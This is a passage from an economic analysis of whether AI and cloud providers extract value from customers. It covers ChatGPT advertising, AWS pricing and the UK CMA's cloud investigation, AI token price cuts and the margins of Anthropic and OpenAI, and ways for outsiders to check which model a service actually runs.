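| Revenue from the 300 | $1,500 | $945 | $840 |
| Total advertising revenue | $7,500 | $7,245 | $9,240 |

In the model, advertising revenue is 23% higher after the large fall in cost, even though people see fewer ads and get better answers. Growth in OpenAI's advertising revenue is therefore not, by itself, evidence of extraction. A falling ad load isn't reassuring either, because the provider in the model is a monopolist that cuts ads to increase its profit.

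The model leaves out competition, which would limit how much a real provider could charge people to avoid ads. It also leaves out the history people build up in an assistant over the years, which would let the provider charge more.

OpenAI's free plan lets users avoid ads by accepting a lower message limit. Suppose the plan allows 50 messages a day with ads and 30 without. If OpenAI later cuts the ad-free limit to 10 and leaves the other unchanged, users who avoid ads give up 40 messages a day instead of 20. Anyone with a free account could track this difference by recording both limits every month.

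### Experiments on trust, detection and choices

Ads beside an answer can reduce trust in the answer. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted the AI less, because it seemed less neutral, when a product they had explicitly asked about carried an advertising disclosure. If this holds in real AI products, clear ad labels reduce trust in the AI, which gives the provider a reason to make them fainter, as Google did in search.

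People also struggle to notice ads within the text. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product promotions into its answers and gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Many participants failed to detect the ads, and participants rated answers with unlabelled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. User ratings would therefore be a poor warning sign of hidden advertising, since they might rise when it is introduced.

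OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This can be true even if ads reduce trust in the way Qin and colleagues found. If ads lowered a trust score by five points among the 20% of people who saw one, the average for all users would fall by only one point, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing separate results for people who saw ads and for a randomly chosen group who did not.

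Evidence on how ads affect users' choices comes mainly from advertisers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the measurement company WorkMagic found ads raised sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. However, OpenAI chose which results to publicise. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies had been discussing on LinkedIn how ChatGPT ads were not working for them.

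Advertisers can run ads in some regions but not others, then compare total sales to tell whether they are gaining customers or buying back ones that ChatGPT used to send them for free. OpenAI is exploring such experiments with three measurement companies. If additional sales per advertising dollar fell year after year while spending rose, advertisers would probably be buying customers back.

### Testing whether payment changes an answer

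An outsider could test OpenAI's central promise, that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, without the company's help, because small businesses can now buy ads themselves. A researcher could recruit 40 online shops, choose 20 at random to advertise for a month, and ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and during the campaign. The researcher would ignore the ads and count how often the answers recommend each shop.

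The 20 comparison shops should submit similar ads, but with bids too low to win an auction. OpenAI's crawlers may visit an advertiser's web page to review it, and that visit could conceivably help ChatGPT learn about the shop even if payment has no influence.

| Share of answers that recommend the shop | Before | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that pay for ads | 10% | 13% |
| Shops whose bids are too low | 10% | 12% |

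In this example, payment appears to add one percentage point. With 500 answers per shop in each period, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, and more often if some shops naturally gain more than others. This would be reason to run a larger test, but not to accuse the provider. A gap of three or four points would be hard to dismiss as chance.

This experiment can't detect a general shift towards shopping, because that would affect both groups of shops. OpenAI is expanding ads country by country, which makes it possible to look for one. Before ads start in a country, researchers could ask a few thousand everyday questions there and in a similar country without ads, then repeat them six months later. If answers about, say, a child's birthday began to include more products only in the country with ads, that would be a warning, even if no individual advertiser had bought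 a better answer. Volunteers should ask the questions from their existing accounts.

### Growth phase or early sign

John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, thought OpenAI's first ads looked harmless. His *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) compares the launch to Google's 25 years earlier and Facebook's in 2012, and predicts that a much more sophisticated advertising business will follow. He was also struck that OpenAI reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways to buy them.

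OpenAI has used that right often. In May it tested larger images with buttons such as "shop now", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. Rows of products from several sellers followed in August, and Sponsored Agents in September. On 5 October OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT is creating an image. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* describes an ad with several images, available from 26 October.

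The evidence that ChatGPT is still in its growth phase is fairly strong. OpenAI has been adding countries and still has unsold ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI made agreements with two ad technology companies to fill it. A company extracting value from users who can't leave would not normally have much unsold space. But as OpenAI fills that space, people will see more ads without any change in its rules, as Pandora's experiment showed for radio.

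The number of ad formats is weak evidence of a turn to extraction, because a new format may replace an old one. Where ads appear matters more. A larger picture under an answer uses the same space as before, whereas an ad during image generation fills a wait that previously had no ads. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the image-generation ads as more space for advertising. Sponsored Agents are a bigger change, because the ad becomes a conversation. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

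Ads on more expensive plans would be a clearer sign of extraction than another ad format. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI promised to always offer an ad-free plan but left open whether other paid plans would get ads. If OpenAI added ads to the $20 Plus plan without lowering the price, subscribers would have to accept them or pay more for the ad-free service they already had.

The United States is the best place to look for an early change, because ads have run there longest. Countries where ads have just launched have few advertisers, which lowers the worldwide average ad load and could hide a rise among Americans for as long as OpenAI keeps adding countries.

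## Do prices that lag behind costs give warning? Cloud computing

Apple's commission stayed flat, and Google raised its ad prices without showing more ads. In cloud computing, where firms rent computers and storage in a provider's data centres, most posted prices fell. A customer whose bill shrinks every year may still be overpaying if the provider's costs have fallen faster, but sees little reason to complain.

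### How fast Amazon's prices fell

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider at the time, began posting its prices online in 2009. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2021), Byrne, Corrado and Sichel used archived web pages to recover those prices for each quarter through 2016.

A simple comparison would mislead, because AWS kept replacing its machines with better ones. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, Byrne and colleagues therefore estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

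ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(processor power) + b₂ ln(memory) + b₃ ln(disk space) + δD

D is 1 for prices in the later quarter and 0 for prices in the earlier one. The b terms measure how much more customers pay for a better machine. The median estimate for memory was 0.63, so a machine with 10% more memory cost about 6% more. δ is the change in price for a machine of the same quality, and a δ of −0.05 means a fall of about 5%. Storage needed no adjustment for quality, since a terabyte in 2016 was much the same product as a terabyte in 2009.

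| Average annual price change | To end of 2013 | 2014–2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (from 2009) | −5.1% | −10.5% | −6.9% |
| Databases (from 2010) | −3.3% | −22.6% | −11.6% |
| Storage (from 2009) | −12.1% | −25.1% | −17.3% |

AWS kept its prices the same in most quarters and cut them in steps. It made the largest cuts in the first half of 2014, as Microsoft began to post cloud prices, and Google began posting its prices later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was partly responding to this competition. In computing, new machines cost about as much as old ones but were far better, so the price list alone would not have shown the 28% fall in quality-adjusted prices.

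In the quarterly figures, the index for computing dropped by about 5% a year after the 28% fall until the end of 2016, the same pace as before 2014. New rivals therefore seem to have brought one large cut in computing prices, rather than the lasting faster decline that the averages suggest. Database prices, however, did keep falling faster than before.

The indexes cover only the prices that customers pay without a commitment, and larger customers usually pay less. Byrne and colleagues also had no sales figures, so a rarely used machine counts as much as a popular one.

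Later evidence is more mixed. *Appendix F* of the CMA's cloud investigation found that most products in Microsoft's five largest cloud services became cheaper after inflation, but a significant share became more expensive, and some more than doubled in price. The AWS data was not comparable, so the CMA could not extend the AWS record in the same way.

### Whether costs fell faster

A price index cannot show whether a provider passed on its savings. Suppose the price of a unit of computing halves in six years:

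| | First year | Sixth year, savings passed on in proportion | Sixth year, some savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Cost | $72 | $36 | $32 |
| Operating margin | 28% | 28% | 36% |

AWS's operating margin was fairly steady until 2023, which suggests that its prices and costs moved roughly together. The margin then rose, reaching 39% in the first quarter of 2025. Some of the movement may be due to accounting, since AWS, like Google, has changed how long it assumes its servers will last.

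An operating margin also leaves out the return that investors need on the money tied up in data centres. The CMA estimated this cost of capital with a standard formula:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate)

β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. The CMA's lowest assumptions were a risk-free rate of 0.2%, a β of 1.0 and a market return of 6.2%, which gave a cost of equity of 6.2%. Adding 2% inflation and allowing for tax raised it to about 10%. The highest assumptions gave about 14%.

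| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Return on capital | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Share of revenue above full cost | 19% | 19% | 16% | 14% | 20% |

The first two rows are the CMA's figures, and the last is calculated from them, assuming investors need a 14% return. In 2024 AWS made 37 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue and a 30% return on capital, so it was using about $1.23 of capital per dollar of revenue. A 14% return on that capital would be 17 cents, leaving 20 cents of profit above what investors need.

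AWS's margin rose by seven percentage points between 2020 and 2024, but the gap between price and full cost widened by only one point, because AWS needed much more capital for each dollar of sales. The gap stayed well above zero throughout, but it narrowed until 2023 before widening again. If AWS had simply been extracting more and more, the gap would probably have grown steadily.

These figures depend on an estimate of what AWS owed its suppliers and others. Even when the CMA ignored those debts, which lowers the return, it was at least 23% in each of the five years. AWS argued that the CMA should count its brand and other intangible assets as capital. The CMA found no evidence that AWS had spent money specifically to create a brand asset, and adding the intangible assets AWS had acquired changed the return by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Microsoft's Azure has also earned more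 than its cost of capital since the 2021 financial year.

As with Google's search profits, a high return might reward a better service. It is stronger evidence of extraction if customers cannot easily leave.

### What kept customers from leaving

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). That is far below the 11% of enterprise teams that changed AI provider. Customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation of cloud services, so some stay because they are satisfied. But many thought the costs of moving outweighed the benefits. Providers' services differ in features and interfaces, and a firm's staff may know only one provider's.

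Customers who leave may also have to pay an egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's data centres. Suppose a firm stores 100 terabytes at $20 per terabyte a month, and its provider charges $80 per terabyte to take the data out. Leaving costs $8,000, or four months of storage. If the storage price halves and the egress fee stays the same, leaving costs eight months of storage. The firm's bill has fallen, but a rival now has to offer a larger percentage discount to make moving worthwhile.

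The CMA's *Appendix M* reports that Microsoft, AWS and Google barely changed their standard list prices for egress (moving data out) in about five years. The CMA calculated what UK customers would pay to move all their data out once, rather than relying on what they actually spent on egress, because customers who find the fees too high don't move their data. Spread over a typical three-year contract, the one-time charge averaged less than 5% of a customer's annual cloud spending, though it was higher for small customers. For a few customers it was more than 10%.

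AWS objected that customers don't necessarily move everything when they switch. The CMA replied that AWS's own free switching programme had required them to move everything within 60 days. Microsoft pointed out that the calculation leaves out the discounts many customers negotiate. But the CMA compared the fees with a customer's whole cloud bill, which understates the burden on a business that mostly stores data. The fees are probably an obstacle for some customers, but too small to explain by themselves why so few leave.

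Long contracts can also discourage customers from moving part of their work. Suppose a firm gets a 10% discount for committing to buy services with a list price of $1 million a year, so it pays $900,000. If it moves $200,000 of that work, at list price, to a rival, it loses the discount and pays its original provider $800,000, saving only $100,000. The rival must therefore charge less than half the list price to win the work. The CMA concluded that rivals could still compete profitably against such agreements, and that the agreements in their current form did not harm competition.

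It reached the opposite conclusion about Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft sells Windows Server and the database program SQL Server to its own cloud customers, and also licenses them to AWS and Google. For some products, Microsoft charged these rivals more than it charged some of its own customers.

In an invented example, Microsoft sells a machine for $80 and database software for $70, $150 in total. AWS can run the same machine for $60 but must pay Microsoft $90 for the software, so it makes no profit if it matches Microsoft's price. Anyone looking at AWS's margin on this customer would think competition was working well, although the customer cannot get a better price anywhere. One provider's markup can therefore be hidden in a rival's costs.

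### The UK decision and the EU Data Act

In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that Microsoft and AWS each had significant market power and that Microsoft's licences made its two main rivals less competitive. As an illustration, it calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% too high. It recommended investigating whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on them. Both companies criticised the report, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

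The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to start with those cloud investigations. Its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes what the two companies agreed to do instead. UK customers who switch can move their data out for free for at least 180 days, even if they leave only one service. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more for transfers than the provider's own cost. Microsoft, AWS and Google will also connect their data centres directly.

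The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, and planned to open an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May. It also planned to review the cloud changes after six months. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presented the changes as a response to issues the CMA had raised, so they are better evidence of regulatory pressure than of competition.

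The EU has put similar limits into law. Under its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching at all. Customers who use two providers side by side can still be charged for moving data between them, but only at cost. Outsiders will find that limit hard to check, because only the provider knows what a transfer costs.

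The Act doesn't treat penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, so a provider could lose its egress fees and still use long contracts to keep customers. If switching remains below 1% a year in 2028, after the January 2027 date has passed, egress fees were probably not the main obstacle.

### Scarce computing capacity for AI

Higher prices for AI computing could reflect a shortage rather than extraction. Anthropic bought costly short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but that doesn't show that prices rose for everyone, because capacity bought at short notice usually costs more.

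A shortage should raise prices for both new and existing customers, and prices should fall again as data centres open. If an hour on an AI chip goes from $2 to $3 for everyone, scarcity is a plausible explanation. If new customers still pay $2 and only customers of several years pay $3, the provider is probably charging long-standing customers more because it is hard for them to leave. The provider's margin would rise in both cases, so the gap between price and cost isn't enough to tell which is happening.

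### What a regulator could have known, and when

The CMA could calculate from Amazon's published accounts that AWS's return on capital has been above its cost of capital every year since 2015. A regulator who wanted three such years in a row before acting would have had them in early 2018, though it would still have needed to find out how many customers were switching. Early 2018 was more than four years before Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began its study of the cloud market in October 2022, and about seven years before the CMA's decision.

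The evidence doesn't show that exit fees gave an earlier warning. The CMA found that list prices for egress barely changed, but that finding covers only about five years, and AWS was already earning high returns by then. An unchanged fee also doesn't show when a provider turned to extraction. Exit fees are more useful for explaining why a gap between price and cost might last.

| Test | Posted prices | Price against full cost | Exit fees |
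|---|---|---|---|
| Changes before the harm is visible | Fails: AWS's prices fell while its returns were high | Passes at AWS, but only after several years of accounts | Unproven: list prices barely changed |
| Separates extraction from harmless causes | Fails: costs may have fallen faster | Partly: shortages and better products also widen the gap | Partly: fees make leaving harder, but were small for most customers |
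| Outsiders can observe it | Passes, after adjusting for quality | Partly: Amazon reports AWS's profits separately, but the CMA had to estimate Azure's | Partly: list prices are public, but discounts are not |
| Hard to manipulate | Fails: a provider can keep exit fees and licence prices high | Partly: companies choose how to spread costs | Fails: a provider can use long contracts instead |

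## AI prices, computing costs and margins

Between 2009 and 2016, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lowered its computing prices by roughly 40% after adjusting for quality. OpenAI cut the price of its Sol models by at least 60% in about three months of 2026. Price cuts alone don't prove that customers are getting a fair deal. But Anthropic disclosed its accounts to investors in 2026 and some of OpenAI's leaked, so outsiders can compare at least part of the AI price cuts with costs.

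### A summer of price cuts

An API provider usually charges one rate for text the model reads for the first time, a much lower rate for text it has already read and kept in a cache, and the highest rate for text it writes. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the price gap between reading and writing comes from physics, not from a choice of margin, because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write one token at a time. Providers still have some choice over the size of the gap, though. On Sol, OpenAI charged six times as much for writing as for reading in June, and five times as much by late September.

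Woolf lists the main announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
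| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
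| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

The timeline's $20 output price for Sol after the August cut is doubtful, because OpenAI described the cut as about 20%, which would make the price $24. Woolf names Google among the competitors that put pressure on prices, but the timeline leaves out Google's prices. In November, Sacra still listed Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 at their September input and output prices.

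The cuts were uneven. Luna, OpenAI's small model, cost 90% less to use at the end of September than in June. Anthropic cut the input and output prices of its Opus models by 20% but kept those of Fable, its most capable model, at $10 and $50. OpenAI then set the same prices for Astra. Prices fell most for work that many companies' models can do, while customers who needed the strongest model got no cut in input or output prices. That is a reason to track the prices of the most capable models separately. But their high prices may not last long. Woolf found that GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Astra, and OpenAI released it 26 days after Astra at a fifth of the price.

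Anthropic cut Fable's price for cached tokens from $1 to 25 cents. This matters a lot for coding agents, which reread the whole conversation at every step. For example, an agent might use a million tokens on a task, of which 970,000 come from the cache, 20,000 are new input and 10,000 are output.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.97 | $0.24 |
| New input | $0.20 | $0.20 |
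| Output | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $1.67 | $0.94 |

In this example, the bill falls by 44%. Woolf estimates 70–75%, assuming that cached text accounts for 96–99% of an agent's cost. Here, cached text accounts for 97% of the tokens but only 58% of the cost. Two customers on the same price list can therefore get very different price cuts, depending on how much their agents write.

### What the price indexes measure

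Several companies publish an average price per token. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens. An index from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, had fallen 48% from $1.22 in late February. Woolf cites a third index, from the software company Vercel, in which the average token cost 43% of its April price.

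The average price per token can fall without any model's price changing. Suppose customers send half their tokens to a model that costs $2 per million and half to one that costs $0.40, so the average is $1.20. If they then send 80% to the cheaper model, the average drops 40%, to $0.72. Silicon Data's index includes this kind of shift. Caching has a similar effect, because longer agent sessions reuse more text and cached tokens cost less than uncached ones.

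Ramp's index covers only what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, so price cuts, caching and moves to the two companies' smaller models can explain its fall, but customers leaving for Chinese open models can't.

None of these indexes measures the cost of a fixed level of capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At its recent pace, Silicon Data's index would fall about sixfold in a year. The difference is probably partly because customers spend some of the savings on better models.

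A company's AI bill can rise even as the price per token falls. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' alarm at their AI bills in June and cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. A bill that grows because a firm gives AI more work isn't a price increase. But extraction means charging without a matching gain, and surveys like Bain's at least provide data on the gain. According to Ramp, businesses then held their token spending flat for two months while their usage kept rising.

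### Lower costs, rivals and open models

Anthropic said Opus 5.5 has a lower price than Opus 5 because it takes less computing to serve. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic was most visible on 22 September, when both announced cheaper models.

Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another possible explanation for OpenAI's price cuts. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Woolf points out that without its 80% price cut, Luna would have compared worse than another DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. This explanation fits the uneven cuts best, since OpenAI cut prices most on the small models that open ones can most easily replace.

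PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders are funding the difference. If so, part of a later price increase would bring prices back up to cost.

If lower serving costs fully explained a drop in price, a provider's profit on each token would stay about the same. If rivals forced prices down faster than costs fell, that profit would shrink. If the provider cut its price by less than its costs fell, the profit would grow, even though customers would pay less.

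| Per million tokens | Before the cut | Whole saving passed on | Part of the saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Cost of serving | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Profit | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 75% | 88% |

In the middle column, the gross margin rises from 60% to 75% even though the provider passed on all its savings to customers. Gross margin is a percentage of the price, so it rises when price and cost fall by the same number of dollars. A rising margin therefore doesn't prove that a company is keeping its savings, and telling whether it is also requires the profit in dollars.

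### What Anthropic's 85% margin leaves out

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites an 85% margin from the company's October prospectus. This matches Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on serving customers' tokens.

That calculation leaves out most of what Anthropic spent on computing. Sacra's figures imply that all computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the same six months. About $6.5 billion of it therefore went on training, research and anything else that wasn't serving customers. (The $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research and development is larger than this, so it probably includes researchers' pay.)

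| For every $100 of Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Serving customers' tokens | $15 |
| Other computing and infrastructure | $40 |
| Everything else, including pay and marketing | $49 |
| Operating loss | $4 |

Anthropic's customers didn't cover the full cost of training its models in this period, although paying $100 for something that costs $15 to supply might suggest extraction. The table doesn't show whether the $40 was well spent on their behalf. Some of it paid for the models they were using, and much of it presumably paid for models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

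Earlier estimates of Anthropic's gross margin were far lower. Epoch AI cited a 40% margin for 2025 from The Information, which implies about $2.7 billion in serving costs on revenue of $4.5 billion. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. That looks too low, because the filing shows that computing took 48% of revenue in that quarter. Even if all of that computing had gone to serving customers, the margin would have been 52% before other direct costs. Those costs, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, could explain part of the gap if PitchBook counted them.

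Anthropic's margin figures of 40% and 85%, a year apart, may not measure the same thing, because nobody has published the 2025 figure using the prospectus's definition. Even if the margin did double, the cause would still be unclear. Anthropic cut some prices in 2026, but its serving costs per token could have fallen much faster.

### Revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic's prospectus defines compute efficiency as revenue divided by all spending on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. Sacra gives 1.72 for the third quarter. The other rows below come from the same published totals.

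| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per computing dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

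Anthropic's ratio tripled in six months. But the ratio combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of training models, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to how customers are treated. Suppose a provider has $10 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion on serving customers and $5 billion on training. Three quite different changes would produce the same ratio.

| $ billion | At first | Twice as many customers | Prices up 45% | Training halved |
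|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 14.5 | 10 |
| Serving | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Revenue per computing dollar | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 70% | 79% | 70% |

Only a price rise could be extraction, and only gross margin distinguishes it from a change in the mix of training and serving costs. Gross margin also rises when serving becomes cheaper, so a rise needs a separate check. The mix mattered a lot at Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving. Its revenue was about 1.7 times the cost of serving but only about two thirds of the combined cost.

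Growth is the most likely explanation for most of the rise to 2.08. Revenue increased 144% in the second quarter alone, far more than any list price did. But one quarter's figures can't show how much of the rise came from spreading training costs over more sales and how much came from wider margins on each sale. To separate the two, an outsider would need the split of computing costs between training and serving for several quarters, ideally including one with slower growth.

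The fall to 1.72 is also hard to interpret, because it came in the quarter when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. If the same capacity would have cost about a third less under multi-year contracts, the ratio wouldn't have fallen. In the passage of the amended prospectus that Rijo quotes, Anthropic said only that short-term capacity costs "significantly more".

Price cuts also helped lower Anthropic's margin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Adding back the roughly $600 million lost to price reductions and discounts would raise it to about 18%, though customers might have used less at the old prices. The biggest cut came late in the quarter, when Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will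 be the first to show its full effect.

Anthropic's computing contracts will put more pressure on its ratio of revenue to computing costs. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of commitments fall due in the year after September, and estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year in late October. If revenue stayed at that level and all those payments counted immediately as computing costs, the ratio would drop to about 1.15. Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep it at 1.72. These figures are rough because some of the money may buy equipment whose cost the accounts spread over several years.

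Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, by value, of the $630 billion of infrastructure deals described in its first filing. A provider with idle machines it has already paid for might cut prices to fill them, and might also raise prices for the customers least able to leave. A falling ratio would therefore warn of pressure on the company a little before anyone could tell how it would respond.

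### OpenAI's 39%

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so its figures come from documents that reporters have obtained. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, saw audited accounts with 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which is a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, relays a report by The Information that the margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier.

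The margin therefore rose or fell, depending on the comparison. 龙 treats the 39% as an improvement on 33%. On the Chinese business site Huxiu, 张贝贝 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, compares it with about 42% for the whole of 2025 and calls it a decline. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled between the two first quarters, so the first quarter of 2025 made up a small share of that year's total. Without that quarter, the 2025 margin was about 44%, so it had fallen around five points by the first quarter of 2026, before the summer's price cuts.

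How a company classifies its costs can shift its margin by several percentage points. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI counted $6.0 billion of this as cost of revenue, $10.6 billion as research and development, and $527 million as sales and marketing. Zitron doesn't explain what the $527 million bought. If it was computing for people trying the product for free, OpenAI could have counted it as a cost of serving users, which would have lowered its 2025 margin from 43% to 39%.

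For the same reason, it isn't safe to conclude from 39% and 85% that Anthropic charges more than twice as much above cost as OpenAI. Part of the gap is probably real, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The rest could come from differences in what each company counts. The two companies look more similar in revenue per dollar spent on computing. OpenAI took in 76 cents of revenue in 2025 for every dollar it paid Microsoft, and counting its other suppliers would lower that figure. Anthropic took in about 62 cents per dollar spent on computing.

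### Price rises that leave the price list alone

A customer's bill depends on how many tokens a job takes as well as the price per token. If a provider cut its token price by 20% and released a model that used 50% more tokens for the same job, the bill would rise by 20%, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Newer models often generate long reasoning text before they answer, and customers pay for that text whether or not they can read it. The token count can also change because models split text differently, as Qwen and DeepSeek do.

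A provider can also raise bills less obviously, without changing any posted rate, by clearing its cache sooner. In the Fable 5.1 example, 97% of the tokens came from the cache and the task cost 94 cents. If only 90% came from the cache and 7% more were billed as new input, the task would cost $1.63, almost as much as before the 75% cut. Customers could detect this by checking their bills, which list cached and new tokens separately.

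Providers may also charge fees on top of token prices. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents costs $0.08 per hour of active use plus the usual token fees, according to Sacra. That is small compared with the cost of the tokens an agent uses in an hour, but it is still worth recording because extra charges can grow while the main price stays nearly flat, as happened with Amazon's commission and its other charges.

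For subscribers, a lower usage limit is equivalent to a price rise. 张贝贝 notes that ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023. If a $20 plan goes from 200 long tasks a month to 150, each task costs 33% more at the same headline price. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, argues that a provider whose users outgrow its computing capacity has to limit use, raise prices or take machines away from training. Limits can also loosen. Woolf reports that the 2026 price cuts applied to usage within coding tool subscriptions too, so subscribers got more for the same fee.

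A discount for sharing data can work in a similar way. Suppose a provider charges $4 and offers 25% off to customers who let it train on their data. Later it raises the price to $5 and the discount to 40%. Customers who share still pay $3, but those who can't, such as hospitals and law firms, now pay a quarter more. If most customers share, a regulator tracking the average price might see very little change. Privately negotiated discounts can have the same effect, and Anthropic includes them in the $600 million without saying how much they contributed.

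### Checking which model answers

A provider could also save money by quietly supplying a worse model at full price. It might compress the model or send some requests to a smaller one.

Researchers have a good test of whether a service is running the model it advertises, provided that model is openly available. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to commercial services and to copies of Meta's Llama models with the original weights, then compared the answers statistically. Any single answer can differ by chance, but the patterns should match over many prompts, and they didn't match at 11 of the 31 services tested. A software error or a deliberate, harmless speed-up can also change answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, but customers of those 11 services weren't getting quite the model they had chosen.

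Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of Claude or GPT, but outsiders can save a model's answers at launch and compare them with later ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did roughly this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They traced part of the fall to the later version being less willing to work through a problem step by step when asked. The model may have been as capable as before, but the change in behaviour could still cause problems for a business whose software depended on the old behaviour.

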